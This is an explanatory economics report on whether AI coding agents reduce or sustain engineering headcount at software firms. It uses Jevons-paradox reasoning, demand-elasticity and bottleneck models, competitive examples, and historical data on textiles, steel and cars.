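# AI automation and staffing at software firms: whether rising output expectations keep headcount up

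## The claim and the terms it depends on

Software firms were among the first employers to have AI do a large part of their main work. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, yet they are still hiring engineers. Economists, executives and programmers disagree about why the hiring continues and how long it will last. Much of the disagreement is about how customers and managers respond when software becomes cheaper to make.

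Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a clear case. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads its programming tool Claude Code, said he had written no code by hand for more than two months. Cherny thought that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code came from AI, according to Nolan (2026) in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*; a company spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90%. Cherny's team was still hiring, but it now wanted mostly generalists, because the model could fill in details that specialists used to supply. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

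"Hiring paradox" is a loose, informal label for the observation that firms keep or add staff whose work AI is automating. This is less strange than it sounds, because automating a task need not remove the job that contained it. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* illustrates this with radiology. Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. AI has since spread through medical imaging, and radiologists are in short supply. Part of that shortage is due to an ageing population, so radiology is evidence that automation and rising demand for staff can coexist, but much weaker evidence that one causes the other.

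### A chain of four links

One explanation for the paradox is that people respond to cheaper work by asking for more of it. Spelled out, it is a chain:

1. AI lowers the cost of a unit of work, such as a new feature or a repaired fault.
2. Customers or managers come to expect more features, better ones, or faster delivery.
3. Meeting the new expectation takes human labour.
4. Headcount therefore holds or grows.

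In *Jevons paradox* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison gave an early version of this claim, that cheaper code might increase demand for custom software so much that firms would want more engineers. He offered it as one possibility, which is about the right strength, since demand might not rise that much, and firms might meet higher demand without more engineers.

The cost of producing software may not fall much, because checking AI-written code can take up the time engineers save by not writing it themselves. Even if the cost does fall, customers may not want more software than they already have. Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, asked whether cheaper professional work will unlock unmet demand, or whether suppliers were already meeting most of the demand and will now do so with fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario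 Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported Amodei's remark in May 2026 that companies can choose to do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or to do more with the resources they have.

Even if output expectations rise, machines might do the extra work. The most confident statements of the claim make this easy to miss. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the document-storage company Box, wrote in December 2025 that "Jevons paradox is coming to knowledge work" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He predicted that most AI use would go to things workers do not do today, including software projects that nobody would have started and contracts that nobody would have reviewed. That prediction is about the amount of work and leaves open how much of it people will do.

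More human work also doesn't always mean more employees at the same firm. Existing staff can work longer hours, the firm can use contractors, or the work can arise elsewhere. Levie's argument partly supports the last possibility. In O'Reilly's *The World Needs More Software Engineers*, he reasons that engineers have clustered at technology companies because software projects cost too much to justify anywhere else. If AI agents make an engineer two to ten times as productive, he argues, projects that never paid become worth doing, and demand for engineers spreads across the whole economy. Headcount at software firms could still fall if that happened.

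It is also unsafe to infer from steady headcount that the chain holds, because other causes can produce the same result. A company whose sales are growing for unrelated reasons will hire whatever its tools do, and a company may keep people because dismissing them is expensive.

### Measures of staffing and of demand

A café can illustrate most of the terms. Its *headcount* is the number of people it employs at a given time, say twelve. *Hiring* counts the people who join over a period, such as two new baristas this spring. *Separations* count the people who leave over a period, for any reason. If one barista resigns that spring, another retires and the owner dismisses a third, headcount ends at eleven. A *job advertisement* is the card in the window. It shows that the café intends to hire, and it looks the same whether the café is replacing someone or opening a second counter.

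These measures can diverge for a long time. Take an invented software firm with 1,000 engineers, where 100 leave and 100 arrive in a normal year. If the firm cuts hiring by 60% and dismisses nobody, it ends the year with 940 engineers. Graduates looking for work there would face a steep drop in hiring, even though the annual report would show headcount down only 6%. Headcount would fall even less if fewer engineers resigned because other firms had also stopped hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue from the economic literature that AI affects employment through "slower hiring rather than increased separations". Headcount is therefore slow to show the effect of a tool that has spread within a year or two.

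*Output expectations* are the quantity, quality and speed of work that customers or managers treat as normal for a given price or team size. They rise at a café when customers who used to be content with filter coffee start wanting a flat white with a choice of milks for the same money. Even if the owner buys a much better machine, the staff may be as busy as before. Expectations rise at a software firm when a manager who used to accept a new version every quarter starts wanting one every week from the same team.

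*Price elasticity of demand* is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If a café cuts the price of coffee by 1% and sells 2% more cups, the elasticity is 2. For table salt it is close to zero, since hardly anyone uses more salt when it gets cheaper.

The *Jevons paradox* occurs when using a resource more efficiently raises total use of it, because demand grows enough to outweigh the saving. It is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. Angelo explains that in the version about jobs, the resource is labour. In the café example, a new machine cuts the barista's time per cup from two minutes to one, and the owner lowers the price. If sales rise from 100 cups a day to 300, barista time rises from 200 minutes to 300, and the paradox holds.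 If sales rise only to 150 cups, barista time falls to 150 minutes, a quarter less than before, even though the café sells 50% more coffee.

People often call that second outcome the Jevons paradox too, because output has gone up. For employment it is the opposite, since fewer people can produce much more software. The claim about headcount therefore requires demand to rise enough to more than offset the labour saved.

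### How software gets made

Writing code is one of several stages in producing software. Somebody first decides what to build. A programmer then writes the code, saving it in increments called *commits*, and bundles the changes into a *pull request*, a proposal to add them to the team's shared code. In *review*, colleagues accept the proposal, reject it or ask for changes. *Testing* checks that the new code works and has not broken anything else. *Release* makes the result available to users, after which somebody has to keep it running. Cherny reported 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. A pull request can be as large as a new feature or as small as a corrected spelling.

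Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who write about the limits of AI, compress the stages into a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI shrinks the middle layer, but in their view better models alone will not be enough to automate the outer two. Levie makes a similar point in Every's *Box CEO Aaron Levie on Why AI Agents Won't Take Your Job*. He notes that an engineer who gets code from an agent must still decide whether the feature is worth releasing, go over it with a product manager, and fit it into a larger system.

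The outer layers matter because any of them can become a *bottleneck*, a stage that limits total output however fast the other stages become. Computer scientists have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Say that writing code takes four days of a ten-day project, and AI makes the writing ten times faster. The project now takes 6.4 days, so a tenfold gain in writing has become a gain of about 1.6 times in finished software. The share of a gain that reaches the next stage is its *pass-through*, and here most of the gain has gone missing on the way.

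Amodei used the same law in May 2026 to argue for a more optimistic conclusion. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people do the remaining 10%, and that part expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. The arithmetic is correct, but at that level of productivity everyone stays employed only if buyers want ten times as much output. If they want only five times as much, half the staff can produce it.

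How much of the writing stage AI takes over depends on the tool. A *coding assistant* suggests or explains code while a person writes it. The person accepts or discards each suggestion, and so has read most of what goes into the program. A *coding agent* carries out a programming task over many steps with little or no supervision. Given a description of a bug, it can search the existing code, change several files, run the tests and open a pull request. Cherny's team used Claude Code, a coding agent, to build most of Cowork, a file-management agent for people who do not program, in about a week and a half.

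An assistant mainly speeds up a person who is already typing. With agents, one engineer can run several tasks at once and spends more of the day describing and reviewing work. Speed-ups measured with assistants are therefore a poor guide to agents. They could be too low, because agents can produce far more code, or too high, because agents can also leave colleagues with far more to review.

### Who expects what in 2026

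Several of the people journalists quote most on this question have changed their positions within a year, so the date of a statement matters. Most of them also have a commercial interest in the answer.

Levie is the most consistent of those who expect demand to absorb the productivity gain. In June 2026 he expected Box to have more employees as it hired for new posts such as AI architect and AI solutions manager, according to The Star's *How 1 tech company created 13 new types of jobs* (2026). In November he instead emphasised that teams that reorganise their work around AI could produce up to ten times as much as others, according to IBTimes UK's *Box CEO Aaron Levie Warns AI Could Create 10X Productivity Gap* (2026). If so, some of the leading firms' growth may come at the expense of slower competitors, and that part would add jobs at the leading firms but not in the industry as a whole.

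Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, did much to popularise the optimistic view. He named it the "Jevons employment effect" in April 2026, and in late May he was still writing that there was no evidence of job losses from AI. On 30 July, he concluded that companies were taking the gain through wages instead of through layoffs. He and his co-author Sania Edlich had used records of how people use Claude to identify the occupations most exposed to AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* that they found slower wage growth and unchanged employment in those occupations. This is good news for headcount, but the slower wage growth is hard to square with the Jevons effect, because a surge in demand for these workers would normally raise their pay.

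Amodei is among those who expect fewer jobs, though he fits that group less clearly than his reputation suggests. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A year later he cited the Jevons paradox but warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. In his June 2026 essay he wrote of a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, and added in a footnote that the usual adjustments, including the Jevons paradox, "may be overwhelmed by the pace of the technology". In December he said that risks to employment could affect how fast the United States deploys AI, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*.

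The payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, and Jack Dorsey, who runs it, credited AI with making smaller, flatter teams possible. *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that by August he was saying Block developed and shipped products faster after losing nearly half its staff, and that other businesses could do the same. If he is right, output expectations can rise while headcount falls by nearly half. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt his explanation for the layoffs, pointing to Block's rapid hiring during the pandemic and the financial pressure that followed. Dorsey now also cites management structure. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), from December, reports that he attributed the cuts to a chain of command that slowed the flow of information.

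Others think it is a mistake to ask for a single forecast for "software jobs". Narayanan and Kapoor say the answer depends on the stage of work, and they are cautiously optimistic about demand for engineers because deciding and delivering still need people. Several economists distinguish between jobs by seniority. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford said in August 2026 that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", but he expects an effect on entry-level jobs, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, holds a similar view, which differs from Amodei's. He sees no material effect of AI on American unemployment and does not expect one within a year, but he sees softer hiring of young workers in the most exposed roles, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s head of economics just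 explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (2026).

The economist Jason Furman (2026) raises the seniority question outside software in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. He estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the thirty-five at the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it, and he worries about the juniors who used to learn by doing that work. He treats what the council should do in future as a separate question, more important than the cost of reproducing what it once did.

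## Theory: when cheaper production adds or removes jobs at a firm

Imagine a firm whose only cost is its engineers, in a market so competitive that it has to pass every saving on to its customers. AI lets each engineer produce *g* times as much as before. A unit of output, say a new feature, now costs 1/*g* of what it used to, and its price falls to match. If the price elasticity of demand is *e*, customers buy *g*^*e* times as many units. Each unit takes 1/*g* as much labour, so the firm's labour changes by a factor of

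*g*^*e* × (1/*g*) = *g*^(*e* − 1).

When *g* is 1.3, the price falls by 23%, and the result depends on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Units sold | Headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +14% | −12% |
| 1 | +30% | unchanged |
| 2 | +69% | +30% |

The firm adds jobs if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and cuts them if it is below 1, regardless of the size of the productivity gain. A bigger gain only makes the change in jobs larger. At an elasticity of 0.5, a threefold gain would cut the firm's jobs by 42% instead of 12%. The formula assumes that the elasticity stays the same as the price falls, but the economist James Bessen found that demand in several older industries became less elastic as the market filled up.

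Nobody has a reliable figure for the price elasticity of demand for software. Narayanan and Kapoor call demand highly elastic. They contrast software with food, since people can eat only so much, while the amount of software produced has grown a millionfold. But computers also became much faster and more common over the same period, so the growth doesn't show how buyers respond to price alone. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) claims only that cheaper production makes new applications worth building. It leaves open the empirical question of whether total demand grows more than proportionally. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto also think it unclear in advance whether demand for coding is elastic enough to raise employment.

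### When engineers are only part of the cost

A software firm also pays for servers, sales staff, customer support and the AI tools themselves. If engineers account for 40% of its costs and the other inputs rise in step with output, a unit that used to cost $100 contains $40 of engineering and $60 of everything else. When engineers become 50% more productive (*g* = 1.5), the engineering cost falls to $26.67 and the total to $86.67, so the price falls only to 0.867 of its old level.

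Headcount holds if sales rise by the full factor of 1.5, which requires

0.867^(−*e*) = 1.5, or *e* ≈ 2.8.

The elasticity needed to keep headcount from falling is much higher than 1. At an elasticity of 2, the firm sells a third more but needs 11% fewer engineers, whereas headcount would have risen by half if engineers were the whole cost. For small productivity gains, the break-even elasticity is one divided by labour's share of cost, or 2.5 here.

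These results assume that the firm passes the full saving on to customers. If it keeps the saving as profit, the price stays at $100, customers have no reason to buy more, and the firm needs a third fewer engineers whatever the elasticity of demand. If it passes on half, the break-even elasticity rises from 2.8 to about 5.9.

A firm with market power won't necessarily keep the saving, though. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models firms that set prices at a fixed 33% above cost once they can adjust output freely. A product that costs $75 to make sells for $100, and if the cost falls to $65, the price falls to $86.67. That is the same 13% cut as under perfect competition. This result assumes that buyers are equally price-sensitive at every price, which real software buyers may not be.

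If the firm spends the profit it keeps on new products, that money can still pay for engineers. Esposito and Zhang allow for this in their condition for paid hours not to fall. The paid work of expanding existing products, maintaining additional ones and developing unfinished ones must together at least equal the labour that AI saves.

### When customers expect more for the same price

So far customers have bought more of the same thing because it got cheaper, and their standards have not changed. A small model shows what happens when output expectations rise instead. Let the labour in each unit be proportional to its quality divided by productivity, so that

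engineers needed = constant × units × quality ÷ productivity.

Suppose productivity rises by half while a firm's price and unit sales stay the same, so price elasticity plays no part. If customers are content with the old quality, the firm needs a third fewer engineers. If they come to expect quality 50% higher, it needs as many engineers as before. If they expect quality 80% higher, it has to hire 20% more engineers, and because revenue hasn't changed, their pay has to come out of profit.

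The assumption that labour rises in proportion to quality is a simplification. If each improvement is harder than the last, so that labour rises with the square of quality, a 22% improvement in quality uses up the whole productivity gain. If an AI agent can make the improvements unaided, even large ones may use up very little of it.

Managers can raise expectations too. In a discussion between Netflix and Amazon engineers on the careers site of Washington University in St. Louis (WashU, 2026), one engineer expects the same output to earn a lower grade in future. The same page includes an estimate that three engineers with AI can now deliver what five used to. At that rate, a team of five keeps all its members only if its manager expects two-thirds more output. But higher expectations don't bring in revenue, so the team can stay that size over time only if someone pays for the extra work or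 the firm needs it to keep its customers.

Competition can create that need. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell rival accounting programs. Each earns $10 million a year and employs 30 engineers at $200,000 each. AI raises productivity by half, so each firm can either cut to 20 engineers and save $2 million, or keep all 30 and make its program 50% better at the same price. If one improves and the other does not, 30% of the laggard's customers switch. The changes in yearly profit are:

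| Choice | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both cut | +$2m | +$2m |
| A improves, B cuts | +$3m | −$1m |
| Both improve | 0 | 0 |

Each firm does better by improving its program, whatever the other does. So both keep their 30 engineers and sell a much better program, but neither gains any revenue, and customers get the entire benefit. The hiring paradox therefore appears even though the market hasn't grown. A manager at either firm could truthfully report that AI had made the engineers far more productive and that the firm couldn't spare any of them.

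The example depends on how readily customers switch. Improving the product is worthwhile only if it brings in or protects more than the $2 million the firm could have saved in salaries, which in this example is equivalent to a fifth of a rival's customers. Companies often find it expensive to replace software they rely on, and if only 10% would switch, both firms would do better to cut staff.

### Growth at a competitor's expense

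*Business stealing* is one firm's growth at its competitors' expense, which adds jobs at that firm but not necessarily in the industry. It can make market demand look far more elastic than it is. If the firm whose engineers are 40% of its costs is the only one to cut its price by 13%, it attracts its rivals' customers as well as new ones, so it might face an elasticity of 4, the value Esposito and Zhang assume for substitution between products. Its sales then rise by 77% and its headcount by 18%. Once every competitor has the same tool and the same lower price, no firm can draw customers from the others this way, and only the elasticity of the whole market matters. If that is 1, every firm ends up with 23% fewer engineers than it started with.

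*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015, 598 of which bought industrial robots. Employment, measured in hours worked, grew 10.9% more at the firms that bought robots than at similar firms that did not. But employment fell at firms whose competitors bought robots. A 20-percentage-point rise in robot adoption, the average in the sample, was associated with a 3.2% fall in industry employment. Growth at the firms that bought robots added 0.7 percentage points, while losses at their competitors subtracted 3.9.

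Firms that were going to grow anyway may also be more likely to buy robots, and the calculation leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries. Acemoglu and colleagues accordingly describe an "overall negative association" in their published abstract. A Cato Institute research brief reports other evidence that automating firms gain both sales and staff, with the same warning that business stealing could make the firm-level result misleading. The percentages don't carry over to software, because production-line robots differ from coding agents, but the same problem of inference applies. Headcount can grow at the heaviest users of AI while employment across the industry shrinks.

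Software firms can also lose work to their own customers. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) considers buyers who use coding agents to write their own programs instead of paying for a subscription. The evidence so far is indirect, such as fewer questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow and weaker demand for easily automated freelance work. Neither shows a customer replacing a purchased program. If many customers did so, people could use much more software while the companies selling it employed fewer engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more engineers overall, but they don't expect big technology companies to get even bigger. They note that most engineers already work in-house at firms outside the software industry.

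### How bottlenecks shrink the effect

The productivity factor *g* has to describe the whole job. Suppose coding takes 30% of an engineer's time and AI makes it three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, 100 hours of work shrink to 80, so output rises by 25%. Even if coding took no time at all, output would rise by only 43%.

Estimates of the share of developers' time spent coding range from 9% to 61%, according to a 2019 paper that reviewed earlier studies and is cited by Narayanan and Kapoor. A threefold speed-up in coding would raise output by 6% at the bottom of that range and by 69% at the top. The paper also surveyed about 6,000 developers at Microsoft. They spent about 15% of a typical day writing or reading code, 14% debugging, 8% running tests and 2% on documentation, according to a blog summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a former IBM executive. Agents can now do some of each. If they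 made all four tasks, which total 39% of the day, three times as fast, output would rise by 35%.

A bottleneck limits how much labour AI saves, and so also limits how far the price falls. For the firm in the earlier example, whose only cost is engineers, a 25% productivity gain cuts headcount by 11% at an elasticity of 0.5, compared with 42% if the whole job had become three times as fast. At an elasticity of 2, headcount rises by 25% instead of tripling. Bottlenecks therefore make the change in headcount smaller in either direction, but they can't by themselves turn a loss of jobs into a gain.

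Engineers do divide their time differently when coding gets faster. In the first example, coding falls from 30% of an engineer's time to 12.5%. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) shows theoretically that people who get better at a task spend more time on it if it can substitute for their other tasks, and less if the job needs all of the tasks done. Coding is mostly the second kind of task, since a feature needs a specification and a review however quickly somebody writes it. Adam Wolff, who works on Claude Code, says in *Engineering at AI Speed* (2026) that his team's bottleneck moved from writing the code to making decisions about the program's architecture.

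### Why deciding and delivering might stay with people

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the work into deciding, executing and delivering, and expect people to keep doing the first and last. People still have to decide what to build, check the result and answer for it, which requires understanding the code and the business.

They argue that deciding what to build means taking into account what users need, where the market is going, what the organisation wants and sometimes what regulators demand. Teams that rush this stage run into problems later. The computer scientist Fred Brooks similarly argued 40 years ago, in his essay *No Silver Bullet*, that better tools remove the "accidental" complexity of awkward languages and machines, but not the "essential" complexity of working out exactly what a program should do.

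Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will make more and more of these decisions. But once a firm can delegate a decision to AI, its rivals can too, and the decision stops being a competitive advantage. People then move on to harder decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no end to this because software keeps growing more complex. The accounting-software example works the same way, except that firms there compete on features instead of judgement.

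They argue that agents are still too unreliable for a team to release critical code that nobody has tested and understood. Even if agents became reliable enough, they say, society could still keep people accountable through liability law, regulation and professional norms. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

This is a good argument that human judgement will stay valuable, but a weaker one about how many people firms will need to exercise it. A company might compete fiercely on product decisions but have five people making them instead of fifty. A law that requires a human to approve each release doesn't limit how many releases one person may approve. The crane comparison has the same problem, since one operator lifts what once took a gang of labourers.

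### If agents take over those stages too

Some companies are already trying to automate delivery. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a talk in which OpenAI's Brian Yang described how his company built the advertising product in ChatGPT with coding agents and no human-written code. The team relied on layers of tests, isolated environments and batched reviews of pull requests. Yang described engineers as managers of agents and warned of sloppy code and unsafe actions. Swerdlow's *Prompt to Prod* (2026) describes engineers at the games company Roblox working towards a process that runs from a written request to automatic release. Both speakers were describing their own companies' work, but the changes affect delivery, one of the two stages that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to resist automation.

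Theory also gives a reason to expect less checking per unit of output. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. When AI performs several steps in a row, a person checks only the last result, so adding a step to the chain adds no checking. But a longer chain is more likely to fail.

In an invented example, a job has three steps, each check takes ten minutes, and every failure means another attempt and another check. If the agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time, checking every step separately takes 33 minutes on average, while checking only the final result takes 14. At 50% reliability, checking every step takes 60 minutes and checking only the final result takes 80. The faster method changes at a reliability of about 58%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that improvements in AI may change little for a while and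 then make a firm reorganise abruptly. They assume that inspecting the final result is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that for critical software, where the engineers responsible for a system have to understand how it works.

If agents do take over these stages, elastic demand no longer guarantees jobs. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out two conditions for a Jevons effect on employment: demand must respond strongly to price, and technology must be a poor substitute for labour. The paper uses a standard production formula in which technology *A* and labour *L* have equal weight:

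output = (½*A*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

The closer *ρ* is to 1, the more easily technology and people can replace each other. If technology improves tenfold and customers want four times the output, a firm with *ρ* = −1, the paper's example of poor substitutes, needs two and a half times as many people. With the same changes at *ρ* = 0.8, its example of good substitutes, technology alone can produce more than the required output.

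The cost of computing matters as well. Take a unit that used to need $100 of engineering, and that now needs $20 of computing plus whatever engineering is left. With full pass-through and an elasticity of 2, headcount changes like this as engineers become more productive:

| Productivity gain | Price | Units sold | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $70 | 2 times | +2% |
| 5 times | $40 | 6 times | +25% |
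| 20 times | $25 | 16 times | −20% |
| 100 times | $21 | 23 times | −77% |

Early on, cheaper engineering lowers the price substantially, and demand grows faster than the labour needed per unit falls. Later, most of the price is computing, which more productive engineers can't reduce, while the labour needed per unit keeps falling. The firm in the last row sells 23 times as much as it used to with less than a quarter of the staff. Cheaper computing would delay the turning point but not remove it. AI could therefore lead a firm to expand its engineering staff for years and then cut it, without any change in its customers' behaviour. In effect, Narayanan and Kapoor expect software firms to stay near the top of this table.

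Coding agents are using more computing power. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that their average request grew from 41,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the quality-adjusted price fell. The paper's estimates of the effect of price alone on token use have conflicting signs. Even if lower prices explained all the growth, this would be a Jevons paradox for computing power, which can happen whether or not firms hire more engineers.

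In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work and that computing power keeps growing. Under these assumptions, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, output grows at the same rate as computing power, and no wage can exceed the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. People may still have jobs, and Restrepo expects them to earn more on average than before, but their work no longer determines how much the economy produces. This result describes the long run under strong assumptions, so it doesn't predict staffing at software firms in the next few years, but it does show that a stage of production can be a bottleneck today without being a permanent source of jobs.

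### Displaced tasks and new ones

A more general account treats production as a list of tasks, each of which a firm assigns to people or machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish two effects of automation. The *displacement effect* lowers demand for labour when machines take over tasks people used to do. The *productivity effect* raises demand for people in the remaining tasks when lower costs lead to more output. Either effect can be larger. New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines add a *reinstatement effect*, which always raises demand for labour.

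Mediocre automation can therefore be worse for workers than excellent automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo call it "so-so" technology. It is just good enough to replace people but saves little money, so there is little productivity effect to offset the displacement. Their example is automated customer service.

A coding agent that needs heavy supervision might be another. Suppose a feature takes an engineer ten hours at $100 an hour. A mediocre agent produces it for $150 of computing and eight hours of review, or $950 in total. The firm needs 20% less labour per feature, but its costs fall by only 5%, so headcount holds only if the elasticity is about 4.4. An excellent agent produces the feature for $20 of computing and two hours of review. This cuts labour per feature by 80% and cost by 78%, so an elasticity just under 1.1 is enough. If review takes up most of the time that agents save, few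 jobs are lost at first, but demand is also much less likely to make up for the loss.

New tasks might offset the demand for labour that automation removes. In software they include designing tests for agents, supervising them and limiting what they can access. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced demand for labour by 0.48% a year (displacement) and new tasks added back 0.47% (reinstatement). Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%. They infer both numbers from changes in labour's share of each industry's income, so the split depends on their assumptions. They also measure demand by the total wage bill, which can grow through higher pay as well as through more jobs. The estimates show that new tasks have at times offset automation almost exactly, but don't always do so. For software,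 much depends on whether agents learn the new tasks as fast as firms invent them. Reviewing agents' code, for example, is a new task for people, but firms are starting to give it to other agents.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, separate three effects of coding assistants on a firm's demand for labour, which come through the scale of software production, the way the firm divides tasks among jobs, and productivity on existing tasks. A change in hiring is the net result of all three, so steady headcount could mean that little has happened or that large gains and losses have cancelled out.

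### Why the first years differ from later ones

Demand usually responds to price more slowly than a firm can adopt a tool. Customers may have signed annual contracts, and products that are viable only at the lower price do not exist yet. Crane and Soto therefore think employment is more likely to rise in the long run than in the short run. With engineers as the only cost and *g* = 1.3, an elasticity of 0.3 in the first year would cut headcount by 17%. If the elasticity eventually reached 2, headcount would be 30% above its starting level.

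Esposito and Zhang simulate this delay for a whole economy. AI becomes 50% more efficient in its use of computing, and starting a new project takes less effort, but existing products can raise their sales only gradually. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6% immediately, recover after about three years and are 0.3% above their old level after fifteen. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours dip by only about 0.2% and recover in the seventh year. Slower adoption therefore means much less work is lost during the transition, even though hours end up at the same level. Whether that level is above or below the starting point depends on how much people use higher incomes to work less. With a stronger preference for leisure, hours are still about 0.5% down after fifteen years. These results cover hours across an economy, so they are not a direct forecast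 for engineers at software firms.

Firms also need time to change how they use labour. In the short run, the model by Demirer and colleagues holds job boundaries, skills and wages fixed, and AI only helps people do their existing jobs faster. In the long run, firms redraw jobs so that AI does longer chains of steps with fewer handovers to people. A firm that kept all its engineers for the first two years may not have reorganised yet. Over time, customers can more easily buy more software, but firms can also more easily produce it with fewer people.

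## Historical evidence: industries and households that gained labour-saving machines

American cotton mills have been automating for two hundred years, long enough to show the slow adjustments that software firms have yet to make. Output per hour grew throughout, while employment grew for a century or more and then collapsed. In *Automation and Jobs*, James Bessen (2017) found the same pattern in steel and cars, and attributed both the rise and the fall to how demand changes as a product gets cheaper.

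### Cloth, steel and cars

In *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, Bessen measured output in yards of cloth, tons of raw steel and numbers of vehicles. To calculate consumption per person, he added net imports to output and divided by the population. He counted only production workers, which leaves out office staff. He made almost no adjustment for quality, so a car built in 1910 counts the same as one built in 2007. The data can therefore show whether customers bought more, but not whether they came to expect better products. If better cars took more labour to build, that labour appears in the data as slower productivity growth.

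| Industry | Yearly growth in output per hour | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.9% (1820–1995) | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 2.4% (1860–1982) | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 1.4% (1910–2007) | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls the elasticities very rough, but they start far above 1 and end far below it. In the simplest case, jobs hold steady when the elasticity is 1.

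In cotton, output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while consumption of cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies more than three times as much labour. According to Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015), power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers rose. Employment in mills making cotton and synthetic cloth later fell, from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Steel employment fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports caused some of these losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

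Bessen points out that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling, so a change in the pace of automation doesn't explain the reversal. He presents this as a problem for Acemoglu and Restrepo's view that mediocre automation is the kind that eliminates jobs.

Some of the early growth came from displacing other producers. Steel rails became cheaper than iron ones by 1883 and replaced them. American output of carriages and buggies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921, as cars replaced them. In 1820 American households still made an estimated 9.6 million yards of cotton cloth a year, equivalent to about 5,600 full-time jobs, and factories then took over this work. Bessen thinks these substitutes disappeared too quickly to affect his estimates. But the number of people making cloth, rails or vehicles of any kind must have grown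 by less than employment in the three industries suggests.

### Why falling prices eventually stop creating jobs

In the early nineteenth century the average American adult had one set of clothing. When cloth became cheaper, people bought a second set and a third. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and when prices fell further they bought some extra curtains and upholstery.

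In Bessen's model, each possible use of cloth has some value to somebody, and people buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. If *F*(*p*) is the share of uses worth less than the price *p*, demand is 1 − *F*(*p*). Competition keeps the price equal to the cost of the labour in each yard. As machines cut that labour, the price falls and people also buy cloth for less valuable uses.

A hypothetical product has 100 possible uses, worth $1, $2 and so on up to $100. Labour, at $10 an hour, is the only cost.

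| Price | Hours per unit | Units sold | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| $80 | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| $50 | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| $20 | 2 | 80 | 160 |
| $10 | 1 | 90 | 90 |

The first $10 price cut doubles sales, while the last halves the labour needed per unit but raises sales by only an eighth. Because the whole price pays for wages, employment rises and falls with customers' total spending.

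In this example, jobs peak at a price of $50, when half of the possible uses are still unmet. Bessen fitted a lognormal distribution, in which a few uses are worth far more than the rest, to each real industry. If population, working hours and imports are held constant, his fitted curves imply that employment peaked when people were buying about 24% of the cloth they would eventually want, 52% of the steel and 70% of the vehicles. So a lot of unmet demand doesn't guarantee more jobs. Levie may be right that companies have many software projects they could never afford, but cheaper code could still reduce the number of engineers while most of those projects remained unbuilt.

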